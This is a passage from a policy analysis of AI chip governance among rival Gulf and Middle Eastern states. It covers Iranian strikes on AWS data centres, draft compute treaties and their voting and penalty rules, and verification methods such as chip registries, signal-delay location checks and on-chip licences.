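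On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the Bahrain outage will last at least nine months. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE has considered putting data centres underground.

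The attacker in every case was Iran, an adversary already at war with the United States and with no American chip supply to lose. The strikes therefore don't directly show how likely Saudi Arabia is to bomb an Emirati data centre, or Israel a Qatari one.

They do show some things that would hold for any attacker. A few drones can disable a region's cloud services for months, and the damage spreads well beyond the owner, to banks and shops that had no part in the conflict. Military use of a cloud company also gives an attacker a public excuse. Iran's Revolutionary Guards accused Amazon of supporting American military operations, and the US military does use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Claude. A state that attacked an Emirati site could accuse G42 of the same thing, given the company's ties to the Emirati government.

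The strikes may also have made such attacks easier to imagine. Before March, a government planning one would have had to guess at the damage and the world's reaction, but now it has an example of both.

### Data centres as hostages

A government can also threaten a data centre to influence an opponent's decision. On 3 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video showing satellite images of Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus that G42 is building for OpenAI with several American partners. A senior officer promised its "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The Guards had also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) lists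 G42, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco among them.

Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the threat worked. A ceasefire followed within days, but both sides had many other reasons for it. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran presented its strike on Amazon's equipment there as retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Iran was treating data centres as targets for retaliation. Bahrain had no say in the American attack.

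Rival allies have less use for this kind of threat. Iran wanted to pressure Washington, and Stargate was a suitable target because its owners and customers were largely American. If Riyadh threatened the same campus during a dispute over Yemen, it would anger Washington, its own patron, to frighten Abu Dhabi. It would risk less by interfering with cables, electricity or a customer's access and denying responsibility. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that someone cut four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024, disrupting about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Houthis denied accusations that they were responsible.

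### Would Washington fight for a server hall?

That CSIS analysis, published before the strikes, predicted that Gulf data centres would bind the United States to the region much as oil once did. American companies need the Gulf's cheap energy and capital, and Gulf governments need American chips. An attack on the data centres would then be an attack on American interests, and Washington might escalate a local dispute by joining it.

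This has some historical support. In 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the United States put American flags on Kuwaiti oil tankers and escorted them through the Gulf. After an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate the next year, the escort mission escalated into a battle in which the US Navy sank or crippled several Iranian vessels.

Attacks on data centres have not drawn the United States into a conflict so far. It was already fighting Iran when the first drones hit Amazon's data centres, so that attack cannot have drawn it in. When fighting resumed in July, US Central Command carried out ten consecutive nights of strikes, which it justified by Iranian attacks on commercial shipping without citing the data centres, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim's CNBC report, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). Similarly, when drones disrupted nearly half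 of Saudi oil production in 2019, Washington blamed Iran but sent troops and air defences instead of bombing it.

American presidents have been even more forgiving when the attacker was a partner. Israeli forces killed 34 Americans aboard the USS *Liberty* in 1967, and the Johnson administration accepted Israel's apology and its explanation that it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. In 1987, while the United States was leaning towards Iraq, an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The Reagan administration accepted that this was also an error and blamed Iran for the wider conflict. Since American presidents reacted this mildly to the deaths of sailors, an Israeli bomb that damaged an Amazon building in Qatar would probably lead to angry calls and compensation rather than war.

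A security guarantee might change this. The 2025 US executive order on Qatar covers armed attacks on the country's "critical infrastructure", which could well include a large data centre, but it leaves the choice of response to the president. A clash between Gulf partners is more likely to spread through Saudi Arabia's defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, which would apply whether or not a data centre was attacked.

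### Whether shared infrastructure keeps the peace

Some people expect shared compute to make conflict less likely. Judd Olanoff, a venture investor, argues in the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* that Israel, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are all building on American chips and cloud services, and will all want to preserve that system. Israel and Saudi Arabia have no diplomatic relations, but they could cooperate indirectly through American companies. An Emirati hospital might send patient scans to an Israeli cancer model. Each connection would give governments another reason to protect the infrastructure by avoiding war.

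Olanoff invests in technology and has an interest in this future, but the mechanism is plausible. The best test is the Dolphin pipeline, which has carried Qatari gas to the UAE since 2007. The UAE burns much of that gas to make electricity. The gas kept flowing throughout the boycott of Qatar that the UAE joined in 2017. Both governments protected the pipeline they needed, but it did not stop them from breaking off almost every other tie.

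Shared compute might also give rivals a reason for restraint, but a weaker one than the pipeline did. The UAE could not easily have replaced Qatar's gas. Saudi and Emirati companies both depend on Nvidia and American cloud providers, but neither depends much on the other's data centres. If Saudi Arabia wrecked a data hall in Abu Dhabi, Humain's chips in Riyadh would keep running. Olanoff's argument would hold between rivals only if they stored data or ran services on each other's territory, and most of his examples of such links are hypothetical.

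American ownership might also deter attacks on data centres. A Saudi or Israeli commander who knows that Microsoft runs a building has a strong reason to avoid hitting it that Iran did not have. But protecting a building does not protect the country around it, just as the American base in Qatar did not protect Doha. A host and its neighbour could still go to war and leave an American data centre undamaged.

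The most hopeful part of the case is that a government that supplies both rivals can threaten both, which gives it the kind of power over allies that Pressman described. But Krebs's warning also applies, since a Gulf state that relies on Washington for both defence and chips can be bolder with its neighbours.

Saudi Arabia's behaviour in late 2025 is a fair test of how far the threat of losing chips restrains a buyer. Saudi aircraft struck Mukalla less than six weeks after Washington approved Humain's chips, when most had yet to arrive and the kingdom had a lot to lose. The Saudi government either did not consider that threat or did not give it enough weight to call off the strike. But Saudi Arabia attacked cargo in Yemen, not the UAE itself, the Emiratis withdrew, and the two governments were coordinating again within ten months. Fear of Washington's response may have helped keep the clash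 small, though the sources on the episode credit other motives, such as the renewed Houthi attacks.

Washington may not have tried to use chip supply to influence how buyers treat their neighbours. Nothing public suggests that any chip licence includes such a condition. American arms contracts, by contrast, limit how a buyer may use the weapons, as President Johnson reminded Turkey in 1964. A Gulf government that bombs a neighbour with its own aircraft does not violate any commitment it has made about its chips.

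## Rules for membership, voting and punishment

Several researchers have drafted agreements under which governments would control chips jointly, with the duties and penalties that Pax Silica lacks. No government has adopted one, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Much recent work focuses on technical checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an agreement into rules, institutions and checks, and studies only the checks. A feud between members would strain the institutions more than the checks, because the institutions have to settle disputes and punish violations.

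A hypothetical dispute between two rival members, A and B, makes the drafts easier to compare. B's intelligence service reports that 2,000 chips have left a data centre in A for a forbidden buyer, and A denies it. A may have a vote on what happens next, a say over who inspects the data centre, or something the other members need, such as gas, a military base or a chip factory.

### A chip agreement modelled on the nuclear treaty

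Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models a proposal on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept those inspections. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set standards for training large models and monitor compliance. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse large shipments of the newest chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that returned to compliance could buy them again.

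The agreement needs few founders, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain. Other states would join to keep buying chips. Members would promise to regulate large training runs at home, meet the agency's standards and record their advanced chips in a registry. Belfield expects China to stay outside, and says the UAE and Saudi Arabia could "chafe" if the agreement limited their access.

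The registry would help B because it would record who last held each chip. A would then have to account for the 2,000 chips, instead of B having to prove where they went.

Belfield does not specify a voting rule for the agency. At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments can find a state in breach by majority vote. Under the same rule, A could not block a finding alone. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. A board's finding can give a rival a public justification for force, although the vote did not cause this attack, which Israel had prepared long before.

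If a member under investigation had a say over the choice of inspectors, it could weaken the inquiry without blocking it. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its inspection agreement allowed. If the member had something the others needed, they might never impose the alliance's only penalty, withholding chips. That penalty does little to a state that makes chips or the machines that print them. It is a serious threat to a state that only buys chips, but Washington would have to carry it out, possibly against a state that hosts its troops.

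### A joint project under American control

Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies would build giant data centres together and train the most advanced models there. The allies would contribute money, chipmaking, energy and researchers. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security.

Belfield considers having members decide by consensus, by simple majority, or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. The United States would risk gridlock or defeat under all three, so he expects it to make the decisions and the other members to be content with consultation, since they could leave. He ranks the project above purely private or national ones for legitimacy and safety, but below them for feasibility.

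In the dispute, B might accuse a company in A of passing on a jointly trained model. Belfield suggests that members could use the model over a network or hold licensed copies. Washington could cut off A's network access within hours, but it could not take back a copy.

The partnership largely avoids rival allies by leaving them out. Belfield's list of likely members includes Japan and South Korea but not Israel, Turkey or any Gulf state. His main analogy, the programme that built the F-35, shows how expensive it can be to punish a partner who makes something the others need. Turkish firms made about 900 parts for the aircraft when Washington expelled Turkey in 2019, and Washington paid to move that work, at a cost Pentagon officials put at $500 million to $600 million. The Dutch company ASML would be far harder to replace than those firms.

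### Two plans for the whole world

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could pause the training of dangerous models everywhere. Governments would agree to cap the computing operations used in a training run, limit how many advanced chips factories make, register every chip and require cloud companies to identify large customers. An international body would set the limits, and national agencies would enforce most of them. Violators could face fines, sanctions and the loss of chips or components.

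Chips under this plan could also carry licences that expire after a set amount of work, and a chip would then stop until an authority renewed its licence. A's vote would matter less here, because A's data centres would shut down if nobody acted. But whoever controlled renewals would have great power over A, including over any hospitals and banks that used the same servers. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a national regulator or a treaty body could renew the licences, but do not say how a treaty body would vote. If B had a veto in that body, it could shut down A's chips over an unproven accusation.

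*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed procedure. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus.

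B's complaint would proceed as follows:

1. B notifies A and the council. A has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it.
2. If the answer does not satisfy B, it can ask for a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Every council member must agree.
3. A must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. A and B must both have approved the inspectors.
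4. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make A give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

A could stop this at the second step if it or a friendly state sat on the council. It could also stall by rejecting inspectors, unless both states had approved a list beforehand. Two thousand chips fill about 250 servers, and the five days could give A time to truck in that many dummy servers before anyone watched the gates.

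Protective actions, which include sabotage and air strikes, are the most dangerous part of the draft for rival allies. A member with "credible evidence" that another is working towards superintelligence could act before the council reviewed the case, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues forbid using this power as a pretext and call it a last resort. Even so, a government that wanted to bomb its neighbour would gain a legal argument for doing so.

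| Proposal | Members | Main promise | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: chip agreement | Chip-making allies, then buyers | Regulate large training runs, track chips | Agency; voting rule open | No large chip purchases until compliant |
| Belfield: joint project | United States, democratic allies, companies | Share money, skills and resources | Washington, after consultation | Not set out; Washington controls access |
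| Al Ramiah and colleagues | As many states as possible | Keep within limits on training and chip output | International body; voting rule open | Fines, sanctions, lost supply, expired licences |
| Scher and colleagues | As many states as possible | No training above 10^24 operations | United States and China, by consensus | Monitoring, lost hardware, sanctions, force |

### Two kinds of veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western sales of sensitive technology to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty, and says it had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed every other member's consent, so each member had a veto. According to Marks (2023), the United States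 used its veto most often.

Greece and Turkey both belonged to CoCom, which kept working through their 1974 conflict over Cyprus. It probably helped that they were voting on sales to the Soviet bloc and not on each other's supplies.

The veto could stop only the sales that members declared. From 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had described its machines to Japanese officials as a simpler type. When a man at the trading firm involved wrote to CoCom in 1985, the Japanese government questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reported no violation. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) draws lessons mainly for companies, which need to supervise their subsidiaries and partners.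 The case also has a lesson for governments, because CoCom left the inquiry to the accused company's own state, as a compute agreement would if it relied on A's officials to search A's data centre.

NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the members of CoCom, who wanted to give Russia easier access to high technology after the Cold War, agreed in December 1995 to replace it with the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement now has 42 members, including Russia. They decide by consensus which goods to list, and each then issues its own export licences without needing the group's permission. A member can therefore use its veto to keep a product off the list, but not to block another member's sale, as it could under CoCom.

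Russia has used that veto since its invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the control lists in 2025, and that a growing number of states and the EU adopted the controls anyway. Russia has also held up Montenegro's membership, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). American and European officials have discussed carrying on without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The group still updates its lists, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

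A compute agreement that required unanimity would have to choose between two kinds of veto. If A's supply continued until all members voted to suspend it, A could block its own suspension indefinitely. If each delivery to A needed every member's consent, its rival B could cut off A's supply without proving that A had done anything wrong. Each rival would want the first rule for itself and the second for the other.

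### Vetoes on membership and information

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear exports and had 48 participating governments at the end of 2022, according to SIPRI. It admits new members by consensus. India applied in May 2016 and Pakistan about a week later. China has resisted India's entry on the ground that India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The objection rests on a principle, but China is also India's rival and Pakistan's closest partner. India has since joined the three other main export control groups, including Wassenaar, and China belongs to none of them.

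If India joined first, it could block Pakistan. The same would be true in a compute agreement that let members veto new applicants, so founders would do better to admit rivals on the same day, as NATO did with Greece and Turkey in 1952. But whichever state was ready first would then have to wait for its rival.

A feud can also obstruct cooperation between two organisations that have different members. Turkey belongs to NATO but not the EU, and Cyprus belongs to the EU but not NATO. Turkey does not recognise the Cypriot government and objects to NATO sharing classified information with it. Cyprus has in turn blocked closer Turkish ties with EU defence bodies. As a result, formal cooperation between the two headquarters has been limited for two decades. When the EU sent police trainers to Afghanistan in 2007, it could not reach a general agreement with NATO to protect them, so it had to make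 arrangements with individual countries that had troops there.

Belfield's design would have a similar weak point if the agency that inspected data centres and the states that sold chips were separate bodies. Suppose A sits on the agency's board and B is one of the sellers. A could object to the agency sending the sellers its report on the missing chips. Officials would probably pass the findings on informally, as NATO and EU staff do, but a penalty based on findings shared this way is easy to contest.

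### Majorities and recusal

A simple remedy is to let a majority decide. Another is recusal, under which states with a stake in a case do not vote on it.

Suppose Israel accuses Qatar before a council of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration. Israel votes for the accusation and Qatar votes against it. Each of the other eight has a 90% chance of supporting the accusation if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and they decide independently.

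| Rule | Council accepts a true accusation | Council accepts a false one |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree | 0% | 0% |
| Israel and Qatar recused, the other eight must all agree | 43% | Almost never |
| Seven of ten must agree | 96% | 0.1% |
| Six of ten must agree | 99.5% | 1% |

The table's percentages are illustrative, but they show that recusal makes a great difference under unanimity and hardly any under majority voting, where the two rivals' votes cancel out. Requiring seven votes out of ten would catch nearly every real violation with little risk of punishing innocent members.

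That second result depends on members voting independently. If five of the eight always voted with Washington, Washington would in effect decide, and a council that needed seven votes would accept a true accusation about 90% of the time and a false one about 10% of the time.

Barring an accused member from voting on its own case can also fail, because an ally may block the penalty. Before the EU can suspend a member's voting rights for seriously breaching its values, all the other governments must agree that the breach exists. When the European Commission started proceedings against Poland in 2017, Hungary promised to veto any penalty, and Poland never lost its vote. Gulf states have formed loose camps, so an accused member would probably have at least one ally on any council.

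The Chemical Weapons Convention combines recusal with a default in favour of inspection. A member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. both cite these inspections as a model, but Scher et al. would reverse the default by requiring their council to agree unanimously before an inspection could start.

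In B's dispute with A, the chemical weapons rule would let inspectors in even if several members sided with A. However, no government has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments seem to fear retaliation, and perhaps the embarrassment of finding nothing. Rivals may be less reluctant, so a compute agreement might need to limit requests. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

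The main drawback of majority voting is that strong states may refuse to join. The United States, for example, would have to let other members vote on its own companies. Weighted voting might reassure it. At the IMF, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. If the alliance gave it a similar veto, other members would have to accept that the agreement could never punish the United States.

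### Separate agreements with the patron

If A and B dealt only with Washington, as Israel and Qatar do now, neither could vote on the other, but Washington could ignore B's complaint without explaining why.

India got access to nuclear fuel and reactors without a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States negotiated a civil nuclear agreement with India and in 2008 persuaded the group to exempt India from its ban on sales to states that do not accept full inspections. Taiwan, which cannot join the NPT because few states recognise it, accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, since any agreement needs Taiwan's participation, but China would oppose giving it a seat.

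Pakistan responded to India's exemption in another forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked the conference's talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, arguing that the exemption lets India import fuel for its reactors and save its own uranium for bombs. A Gulf state that resented its neighbour's chip deal could retaliate in the same way wherever it had a veto, for instance in a body on shipping or oil.

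### Penalties that members would actually impose

A 1951 American law required cutting off aid to any government, including CoCom members, that let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc. The law allowed presidents to make exceptions, and they did so repeatedly because the offenders were allies the aid was meant to strengthen.

The Toshiba case went much the same way. On 1 July 1987 members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). Congress punished Toshiba and Kongsberg the next year but softened the sanctions because the American armed forces needed their products, such as Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. The same act allowed tougher penalties for future offences, including import bans and lawsuits for the cost of restoring America's military position.

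Automatic quota cuts, such as those proposed in War on the Rocks, would be easier to impose, but members would have to agree on their size. Suppose member A may buy 20,000 chips a year, and each chip that inspectors find missing reduces the next year's allowance by a set number. If inspectors detect one in four diverted chips, and a legal chip is worth as much to A as a smuggled one earns, the deduction must be at least four chips for each one found missing to make diversion unprofitable. If inspectors found 2,000 chips missing, A would lose 8,000, or 40% of a year's supply. That would be painful, but it would not force A to choose between submitting to the alliance and buying from Huawei.

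The deduction would also put B 8,000 chips ahead, so B would gain from accusing A whether or not the chips were missing. Charging B for accusations that inspectors found baseless would be fairer and reduce that incentive, but it would also discourage honest accusations. Alternatively, members could pay deposits and lose them for violations, with the money funding inspections rather than going to the accuser. Fines don't alter the balance between rivals, but Gulf governments that spend billions of dollars on chips would barely notice a small one.

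An alliance can also suspend a member's vote, which does no harm to the other members. In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, four years after the attacks that their investigators had attributed to the Syrian air force. The suspension passed because Russia could not veto it, as it can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, where attempts to sanction Syria had failed. The suspension did not make the Syrian government admit anything.

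### Chips in a third country

Members could also put their chips somewhere neither rival controls. If A and B both rented computing power in Norway, which belongs to Pax Silica and has plenty of hydroelectric power, neither could move a chip or turn away an inspector. If either broke the rules, Norway could cut it off the same day. Bombing a rival's territory would destroy few of its chips, and an attack on Norway would bring in NATO.

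Rivals have shared a research facility before, at SESAME, a centre in Jordan that produces intense light for experiments. It opened in 2017 with Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Turkey and Cyprus among its members. American banking sanctions made it hard to collect Iran's dues, but the centre still operated. The stakes were low, however, because no member expected it to provide a military advantage. Belfield similarly points out that CERN, the European physics laboratory on which SESAME was modelled, has little military use, while advanced AI has a great deal.

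Computers are subject to the laws of the country that hosts them. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, because Swiss law forbids supplying countries at war. Under a similar law, a Gulf state that went to war could lose its rented computers when its armed forces wanted them. The other members might welcome that, and the state would know the risk when it signed.

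Iran had a worse experience. In the 1970s the shah's government lent $1 billion to a uranium enrichment plant in France and acquired a right to a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution the two governments fell out, and Iran never received the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as a reason to enrich at home. Saudi Arabia and the UAE want data centres on their own soil partly for the jobs and income, but a government that doubted its patron would also see Iran's experience as a reason to want them there.

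## Checking compliance among members who distrust one another

A government that keeps its data centres at home must either let somebody check them or ask its neighbours to trust it. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a member keeps its commitments. In the dispute over the 2,000 chips that B believes have left A's data centre, the checkers would want to know where the chips are and what they are computing.

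*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty methods as deployable now, near-term, needing research, or speculative. The methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also found that most approaches needed years of research, but pointed out that governments can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in.

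### Registries and inspections

A registry is a ledger of chips. The factory gives each chip an identity number, and owners report every sale, move and disposal. Suppose member A began the year with 20,000 chips, received 8,000 and reported selling or scrapping 3,000. It should have 25,000. If inspectors count 23,000, then 2,000 are missing, and the ledger does not show where they went.

Chip registries work best when they start at the factory, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates registries as a near-term option. But owners would first have to declare the millions of chips already in use, and the registry would miss any they left out. Owners could also falsely report chips as broken, so inspectors would need to examine those too.

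Inspections could begin now. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors can also detect dummy servers like those the alleged New York smugglers used. They can pick servers at random and have the chips sign a random number with the secret keys that Nvidia builds into them, which a dummy could not do.

Inspections can fail when the inspected country controls their timing. In the 1960s American inspectors visited Israel's Dimona reactor about once a year and reported no sign of weapons work. Israel decided when they came and how long they stayed, and it hid from them an underground plant for extracting plutonium. Washington probably found it harder to insist on surprise visits because Israel was an ally.

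### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can prove roughly where it is because no signal travels faster than light. The check has three steps:

1. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal goes out and back, so the chip can be no further away than 150 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip:

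maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Dubai gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. It could be in Abu Dhabi, about 130 kilometres away, but not in Doha (380 kilometres) or Riyadh (870). A reply from Shenzhen, China, about 5,900 kilometres away, would take at least 39 milliseconds.

Real replies are slower than the ideal, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. If the reply from Abu Dhabi took 4 milliseconds, the limit would grow to 600 kilometres, an area that includes Qatar, Bahrain and parts of Saudi Arabia and Iran. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one could come from a chip anywhere within the limit.

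The check therefore works well for detecting chips that go to China, which is what worries Washington. It is harder to tell which Gulf state a chip is in, and doing so needs servers close to the data centres. A dishonest operator of those servers could report false times.

The other weak point is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, since a computer in Abu Dhabi could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be expensive. A smuggler might also unplug the chips, so the rules have to treat a chip that stops responding as a possible violation.

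*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years. Versions that resist serious tampering still need research.

### What chipmakers and Congress have done

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated signal-delay checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Because customers run the tool themselves, it also provides poor evidence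 against them.

Nvidia has more firmly opposed remote shut-offs. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. That position may reassure buyers in Riyadh as well as Beijing, since both could worry about outsiders accessing or disabling their chips.

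US Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, originally planned rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported before lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that they could do it.

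The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month. CBO's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that the bill would require the equivalent of ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security and $12 million through 2031. That is cheap, but ten people could not inspect many data centres.

In June Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every exported data-centre AI chip. The department could choose site audits, written confirmation from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, location checks based on signal delay, or another method that works. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, in effect a registry. The amendment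 does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or location checks that need hardware changes, so it drops the plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the committee's bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise audits and extends the original 180-day deadline to one year. The objection about audits is well founded, as Dimona shows.

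Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so the department might require signal checks from Saudi Arabia's Humain and accept written confirmation from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. The mechanisms would be meant to detect chips diverted to "destinations of concern", meaning countries under American arms embargoes and any others that Commerce adds. The system could therefore miss chips moved without permission from a Saudi building to an Emirati one.

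The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's version stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). By November lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared three to be added to the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act had been a leading candidate, but congressional leaders had yet to release the final text.

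### Reports on how chips are used

For billing, cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work takes. Software can use these records to distinguish AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. It rates the method as ready to deploy where the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

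Inspectors could also ask an owner to account for how its chips' time was used. Suppose A has 10,000 Blackwell chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 35% of peak speed, about 317,000 of those hours would complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To show that it had stayed within the limit that month, A would have to account for about 96% of its chip-hours. If A could spread a run over several months, it would have to account for an even larger share.

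To check those accounts, inspectors re-run a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. This requires the customer's code and data, and a computing site that both sides trust to handle them, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to arrange. They prefer a less intrusive check, in which inspectors confirm that chips are wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Such a group can answer text queries, but its outside links are too slow for it to join a large training run.

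These methods look for large training runs, which regional rivals have less reason to fear than governments competing for the most powerful AI. A rival's army would worry about drone targeting, which needs between three and about 300 chips for a thousand drones. A member could do that work in one corner of a data hall and still pass inspection.

### Limits built into the chip

Hardware can also enforce a limit, as with the expiring licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. A licence is a message signed with the private key of whoever controls renewals. In a typical design, a small security circuit on the chip checks the signature against a public key built in at the factory and keeps count of the remaining allowance. One RAND design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of normal performance instead of stopping it.

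The researcher James Petrie proposes spreading about 10,000 of these circuits across a chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. All traffic to and from the chip passes through that processor, which erases its secrets if somebody breaks the seal.

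Chipmakers already sell some of the technology an alliance could use to check compliance. Intel has used licences to unlock features on processors after sale, and Nvidia's H100 can prove which firmware it is running. But Nvidia designed that protection for cloud customers who share hardware, and it does little to stop an owner who can tamper with the chip in a laboratory.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would need another four years to become common. If work began now, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one flexHEG design, which they think engineers could develop and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

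| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in the 2026 ratings | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who last reported holding a chip | Near-term | False reports, undeclared chips |
| Site inspection | What is in the hall that day | Deployable now | Moving chips between visits |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Near-term in software | Stolen keys |
| Usage records | Roughly what kind of work it does | Deployable now if owners cooperate | Disguised or divided jobs |
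| Built-in limits | That a chip stays within its allowance | Needs research | Physical tampering |
| Jointly held keys | That several parties approved a job | Speculative | Collusion between key holders |

### When a neighbour does the checking

The readiness ratings mostly concern engineering. Rivals have further objections even to methods that work.

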